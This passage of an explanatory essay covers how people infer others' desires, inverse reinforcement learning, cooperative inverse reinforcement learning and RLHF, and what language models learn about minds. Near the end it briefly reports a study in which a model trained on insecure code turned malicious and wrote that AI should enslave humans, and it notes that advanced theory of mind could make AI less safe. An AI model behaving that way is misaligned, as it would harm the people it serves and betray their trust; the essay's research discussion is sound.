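| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple movement rules | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The third row is good evidence that adults treat actions as costly, since the model does much worse without that assumption. The last row is weaker evidence for the full model. The movement rules predicted judgements of beliefs about as well as the full model did, although the researchers had to fit five weights to people's answers to get that result. The 0.91 for desires also comes mostly from differences between seven broad types of path. Within each type, people's ratings barely varied, and the model did not predict the small differences.

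A second experiment is harder to explain with the movement rules. Participants knew which of three food carts the agent preferred, but not where the carts were or which were open. They had to infer the carts' locations from the agent's path. The full model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rules.

Baker and colleagues made 78 scenarios for the first experiment but left out five because the agent's behaviour was not consistent with rational action. The results therefore don't show how people interpret someone who seems to act senselessly. The student was a triangle on a screen, following a path that the researchers had designed, so the correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgements, but they can't show how often people are right about real students.

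A person can also see everything relevant and misunderstand it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, tested whether observers allow for this. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery but goes to a fast food restaurant because she doesn't realise she could reach the bakery through an unlocked building. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she prefers fast food.

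In their experiment, 100 people watched simulated walkers cross three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Blocks stood in the way, some with pale notches that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't understand the notches. She reached the pink goal in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. A model that inferred only rewards assigned a high probability to her preferring yellow. A model that also inferred whether she understood the notches got the right answer, as did 70% of the participants. In the three easier cases, at least 98% of participants were right.

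Here the researchers did know what each walker preferred, so they could check people's accuracy. But the instructions told participants that notches are hard to see, that a walker might not pay attention to them, and that everyone picks their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The experiment shows that most people can allow for a misunderstanding once they are told what it might be, though 30% still got the hardest case wrong. It leaves open whether they would have thought of the misunderstanding themselves.

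### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Random noise poorly describes someone who makes the same mistake every time. Suppose Mara wants to ring her grandmother on Sundays, and a call is worth 1 unit more to her than it costs. Every Sunday she puts it off until her grandmother has gone to bed. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with κ = 1 starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the call is worth 1 unit more to Mara than it costs, or 1 unit less. Mara would miss a given Sunday's call 27% of the time under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second, so each missed call multiplies the odds that she doesn't want to ring by about 2.7. After ten Sundays, the observer puts the odds at about 22,000 to 1 that Mara doesn't want to ring, even though she does.

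The mistake is to treat the ten Sundays as independent, when a single habit explains them all. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise criticize noisy rationality because repeated bad choices throw off the inference. The observer could add the hypothesis that Mara wants to ring but always leaves it too late, which predicts ten missed calls perfectly. But a strong dislike of ringing predicts them almost as well, so the observer has to rely on a prior about Mara to choose between the two, and an eleventh Sunday won't help much.

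Jara-Ettinger and colleagues concede that people may make this kind of error when they conclude that someone who failed to help doesn't care. They add that observers may wrongly assume that another person's costs are like their own.

Three years later, Jara-Ettinger wrote that "perhaps the greatest challenge" for modelling theory of mind as IRL is variation in how people think. IRL assumes that everybody turns beliefs and desires into actions in the same way. But people know that others forget things, get impatient and miss solutions that seem obvious afterwards. They also know that two people with the same beliefs and desires may reasonably do different things. He concluded that researchers need a model that is "more human" than reinforcement learning.

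A list of known biases would not be enough, because biases are specific to particular situations and it is hard to know which will dominate in a new one, as Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. They favour resource rationality, the theory that people do the best they can with limited time, memory and attention. Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical of a related idea, that many biases would count as rational in the environments where humans evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

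Jara-Ettinger's group has since studied how people infer what is going on in someone's mind from how long they pause. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation* (2023), Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues showed people videos of a sliding-block puzzle in which a character called Alex pauses, announces "Got it!" and plays the solution. A long pause before an easy puzzle suggests that Alex was daydreaming, and a very short one before a hard puzzle suggests that Alex remembered the answer. Their model estimates how much thinking a puzzle needs by assuming that people avoid unnecessary mental effort. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.92 for daydreaming and 0.90 for remembering. A version that searched for solutions without trying to save effort did worse, at 0.84 and 0.76.

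This is progress on variation in thinking, but it now assumes that people think rationally as well as act rationally. The model allows Alex to drift off or remember, but doesn't allow for someone who always looks for the answer in the wrong place. Berke and colleagues note that people can recognise that others make different thinking errors from their own, and leave the origins of that ability to future work. A later preprint, *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, reports that people judge how demanding a problem is by thinking it through themselves, yet reach unbiased conclusions about others.

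Other researchers have used models in which the person can make mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allows for three kinds: confusing a goal with a similar one, planning badly because of limited resources, and doing something unintended.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who overlook things. They simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice, on which the car slips 40% of the time. They made the problem easier for standard IRL by supplying the driver's true rewards, so it only had to work out whether an extra reward for driving on ice would explain the behaviour. It still failed, producing a driver that was more erratic, sometimes never reached the goal, and largely avoided one of two icy patches that the original driver crossed about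 equally often.

Banerjee and colleagues' method accurately estimated how strongly simulated drivers were biased towards ignoring ice and traffic cones. It did less well with parked cars, because hitting one is so bad that even a driver biased towards ignoring them usually pays attention. It also worked in scenes from real traffic, using 12 minutes of driving per driver, though the drivers whose biases it estimated were again simulated. But the method was given the drivers' goals and used them to infer what the drivers overlooked, whereas someone watching a real driver skid has to work out both.

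## What carries over to machines that learn human values

A machine that learns people's values by watching them has to work out both what they want and what they overlook. Jara-Ettinger's 2019 review gives this use of IRL only a few sentences. He writes that programmers who specify a reward function by hand tend to make errors and leave things out. Systems with IRL can instead infer the function from a person's actions and "use it as their own". He adds that rewards, including those that encode moral values, can then pass easily from one agent to another. The remark appears in a list of what other researchers have done with IRL, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out proposal.

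Three years earlier, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had objected to this kind of copying in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" A robot that copied the desire would compete with its owner for coffee.

How much harm copying does depends on what the reward function rewards. A robot that copies a reward for "Anna has coffee" will fetch Anna her coffee, but one that copies a reward for "I have coffee" will get coffee for itself. Anna's behaviour may not show which reward is hers, because both lead her to get herself coffee. Moral values are often of the first kind, since someone who minds cruelty usually minds it whoever the victim is, so copying is least troublesome for the moral rewards that Jara-Ettinger mentions.

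### One payoff that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley proposed giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. They called this game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The reward function contains a number or set of numbers, θ, which the human knows from the start. The robot has only a prior over the possible values of θ. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and after each step both receive the same reward, calculated from θ.

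The robot updates its belief about θ whenever the human acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best actions for both players can be chosen using only the current state and the robot's belief, rather than the full history. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with private information, though large versions of it remain hard.

The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach. Standard IRL assumes that she does the task as well as possible and ignores the robot. But making coffee quickly and silently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. She would do better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

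Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach a robot. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items first, and then the robot chooses whether to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

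Suppose θ = 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and act on the average, 0.75. At that value, 90 paperclips look much better than 50 of each (67.5 against 50).

| She makes | Worth to her | Robot infers | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
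|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | θ is above 0.5 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own turn to gain 3.2 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice for any θ between about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot in this example interprets her choice as what she likes best, without allowing for the possibility that she is teaching, and she exploits that.

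Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot around a grid before the robot had to act alone. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots learned more from the teacher and then acted better. These simulations show that teaching helps the robot, but they don't show that real people teach this way.

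### People make themselves easy to read

In Philosophy Talk's radio episode *Mind Sharing* (2024), Jara-Ettinger said that reading minds is a joint activity, because people also shape their behaviour so that others can read it. As evidence, he described how people reaching for an object exaggerate the movement when someone is watching, in a way that shows what they are after, and how parents do the same in front of babies. A speaker in a room with only one mug may still call it "the white mug on the coffee table", which takes more words but saves the listener from searching for it.

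He was talking about people and did not make the comparison with CIRL, but the exaggerated reach and the extra words resemble the 0.04 that the woman gives up. Each is a small sacrifice that is worthwhile because somebody else understands. The naive utility calculus can accommodate this if being understood counts as a reward. His 2019 review applies similar reasoning to language. If a speaker says "the big cat" when "the cat" would have been shorter, a listener may suspect that there are two cats. The review also describes a robot that takes a detour through a region to show an observer that the region is safe.

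In *The cognitive scientist studying how children think about others' minds*, an interview with Brookman-Byrne, Jara-Ettinger says that children learn more from an example when they think about why the teacher chose it.

The naive utility calculus may be most useful to a machine when a person is trying to teach it. Ho and Griffiths distinguish models of how people make decisions from models of how people think about one another's decisions, and the calculus is one of the latter. A robot watching someone who is unaware of it needs an accurate model of how she decides. But if she wants the robot to understand her, she will choose her actions according to how she expects it to interpret them, and she will probably expect it to interpret them roughly as a person would. The robot then needs to know the theory she is relying on, even if that theory is wrong about how people behave in general. In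 *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (2023), Hyowon Gweon, who helped develop the calculus, sets out with Fan and Kim what it would take for machines to learn and teach by using commonsense psychology as people do.

### When the robot is wrong about the teacher

A robot can learn what a person wants faster if it expects the person to teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) solves a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in which the human is noisily rational and considers how each action will change the robot's belief. In the paper's example, a woman wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits one turn instead of adding spinach. The robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

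They then computed how often the human and robot would cook the right one of four possible meals. In the first column of results, the human ignores what the robot might infer and the robot uses standard IRL. In the second, the human teaches the robot, and the robot expects her to.

| Noise in the human's choices | Standard IRL | Teaching human, robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | 24% | 29% |
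| κ = 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| κ = 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| None | 71% | 100% |

When the human's choices are very noisy, both methods do about as well as guessing. The 97% is impressive, but the simulated human behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts. If a real cook who wanted salad paused to answer her phone, this robot might take the pause as a sign that she wanted soup and start making it.

Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan asked in 2019 whether it is safer for a robot to mistake a teacher for someone who is simply doing the task, or the reverse. They proved that the first mistake is safer, because a robot that makes it does at least as well as one that makes the second. A literal robot, which assumes people are simply doing the task, is the best possible partner for a literal human, who is doing just that. A robot that expects lessons therefore can't do better with that human. A teacher who adapts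 to the literal robot does at least as well with it as the literal human does, since she could always act as the literal human would. In the office supplies example, the literal robot earns 47.84 with a literal human and 51 with a teacher. The proof assumes that the teacher knows how the robot will interpret her actions, which real people may not.

More than one code can also make sense. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button for a red one. The opposite code would work equally well if both sides expected it. People usually settle on the more obvious code without discussing it, and a robot would have to treat the same code as the obvious one.

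CIRL therefore needs a correct model of the human, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants still applies to it. Suppose a woman values each staple at 0.9 and each paperclip at 0.1, but always does whatever is worst for her. She makes two paperclips. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 more, which are worth 9 to her, when 90 staples would have been worth 81. CIRL excludes this case by assuming that the human acts to get what she wants. Letting her correct the robot wouldn't expose the error, because corrections are also behaviour and hers would always be wrong.

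Ordinary mistakes are a more practical problem. The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) allows for them by inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together. When several explanations fit, it continues to treat each as possible, much as human participants did when they explained the same actions. A robot in a CIRL game can also ask. Jara-Ettinger similarly advises people in conversation to say roughly what they mean and let the other person ask if it isn't clear.

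Researchers now usually call such set-ups assistance games. The computation required had kept these games small, like the kitchen with three ingredients, but in 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, which learns to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. People who built with its help needed fewer actions. The system still plans with a learned model of what its human partner will do, so the quality of that model matters as much as before.

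### Understanding someone without caring

Inferring other people's rewards and costs doesn't make people kind, and there is no reason to expect it to make a machine kind. A con artist has to understand what his victims want, and he uses that knowledge against them. In the model of considerate snack choices by Davis and colleagues, what the chooser knows about the other person is separate from the weight the chooser gives to that person's reward, so a chooser can know everything about the other person and still give their reward no weight. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, accordingly lists advanced theory of mind among the capabilities that could make AI systems less safe.

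Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) defines the robot's reward as the human's reward, so the robot cares about what the human wants by definition. People who build a real system have to make it care. Jara-Ettinger's phrase "use it as their own" also covers this step, but a theory of how people infer what others want does not.

People also have minds like the ones they are trying to understand, which a machine may not. Someone who has climbed stairs with heavy shopping knows roughly how much effort it takes a neighbour. A robot that never tires can't learn this from its own costs. Jara-Ettinger also proposes that a model begin by assuming others' beliefs resemble its own, but this helps only if the beliefs are in fact similar.

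Even people make mistakes when they use their own minds to understand others. On Philosophy Talk, Jara-Ettinger described a study in which people were very good at inferring what others like, less good at inferring what others know, and poor at inferring how others see the world when that differs from their own view. About ten minutes of practice made them much better. People's initial assumptions are therefore partly wrong but easy to correct, and a machine that starts with worse assumptions might also improve quickly if it got feedback on its guesses.

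### What language models pick up from text

In 2019, the prospects for teaching machines this skill looked poor. Jara-Ettinger noted that a leading neural network needed 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old, who would need almost 175,000 labelled lessons a day to learn that way. Language models have since made that comparison obsolete, because they learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about what people did and why, and don't need millions of labelled examples of goals. They still need far more data than a baby, but that no longer prevents people from using them.

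Early tests gave mixed results. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) observed in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that a growing number of tests had not brought researchers closer to agreement.

One of the more informative tests resembles the food truck experiment by Baker and colleagues. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) described someone who walks past an open Chinese restaurant until he can see a Japanese one. It is closed, so he goes back to the Chinese restaurant. He evidently likes Japanese food best. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had 20 hypotheses to choose from and gave the right one a probability of 1.2%, when a blind guess would have given it 5%. It gave the same hypothesis a higher probability, 1.9%, when the Japanese restaurant was open and he turned back anyway,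 which should have counted against that hypothesis.

The researchers then had GPT-4o propose hypotheses and estimate how likely each action would be under each one, and used a program to apply Bayes' rule. The combination assigned the right hypothesis a probability of 48.4% when the restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. This approach resembles Jara-Ettinger's 2019 proposal that a neural network make quick guesses about mental states and an explicit model refine them. The experiment supports his idea for models of GPT-4o's period. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its failure is poor evidence about what current models can do unaided.

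Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested models of the same generation against a large collection of real human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. But people make the same mistake about one another, and the models' inferences from others' choices correlated highly with people's inferences.

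This is good evidence that the models had picked up something like the naive utility calculus, including its errors. That suits an assistant whose user is trying to make herself understood. It is less suitable for a system that has to work out the real preferences of someone who keeps putting off a phone call, because the system will tend to infer, as people do, that she doesn't want to make it.

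### Learning from comparisons

Today's leading AI systems mostly don't learn values by watching people live their lives. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe the predominant method as training on human choices, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers, a model learns to predict which they will choose, and developers then train the AI system to give answers that this model scores highly. The usual formula for the choice is

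p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

where u is the value of an answer to the person choosing. This is noisy rationality with two options and κ = 1. RLHF therefore shares an assumption with the naive utility calculus, and the formula has the same trouble with people whose mistakes follow a pattern.

The formula leaves out people's sense of what might matter to someone. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. You would guess that she likes small classes, not that she prefers names early in the alphabet. A preference model that represents both differences treats them as equally plausible reasons. Yet language models give sensible reasons when asked to explain a choice, so they have this human prior but don't apply it when they learn from comparisons.

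The researchers therefore had a language model suggest ten dimensions that matter in a domain, such as privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas, and limited the preference model to those. They ran one experiment on dilemmas and one on films, each with about 450 people who made 20 choices apiece. The suggested dimensions improved predictions of further choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random dimensions. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, however, and dimensions from a standard statistical method did about as well as the suggested ones for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. The main advantage of the suggested dimensions may therefore be that people can read and correct them.

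Some participants could strike out inferences they thought were wrong. This improved the predictions for dilemmas by a further 4.5 points. It didn't improve the predictions for films, but participants still preferred the resulting description of their tastes. An AI system that asks people whether it has understood them may therefore win their approval without understanding them any better.

Developers also train models on written principles, so the models don't have to infer everything from people's choices. But a reader who wants to know what "be honest" requires in an awkward case still has to work out what the writer meant, which again takes theory of mind.

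### Values that no choice has revealed

Much of what people value never shows in their behaviour. A man may be certain he would never sell his grandmother's letters, but if nobody offers to buy them, nothing he does will show it. To handle such cases, a machine has to extend his values beyond the behaviour it has observed, which is the problem of value generalisation.

Part of the difficulty, according to Jara-Ettinger's review, is that a reward function that gives each state of the world a number doesn't show where the numbers come from, so a system can't use it to predict what they will be somewhere new. Desires also have a structure. Someone may want coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but neither alone. He suggests representing desires as combinations of simpler ones, from which a system could work out a new reward function for each situation. Earlier research along those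 lines had reproduced human-like inferences about such desires. The approach should help with new combinations of familiar things, but it would help less with the letters if nothing the man has done shows how much he cares about his family's past.

Training can also lead a model to generalize values in ways no person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a language model that researchers trained to write insecure code. It began to behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to code, and even wrote that AI should enslave humans. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute such surprises to models' lack of human priors about which lessons are reasonable to draw from examples.

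Some researchers think preferences are the wrong thing to extend. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as general assistant, much as a doctor has duties to patients beyond doing what they want. The people the system affects would negotiate its standards.

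People may well explain each other's choices with a single scale even if their values don't fit on one, so this argument doesn't count against the naive utility calculus as psychology. It does count against a machine that treats the calculus's results as a full account of what somebody values. Under the calculus, a woman who gives up a promotion to look after her father values his care more than the promotion. But she might say she never weighed the two, because she thought looking after him was her duty.
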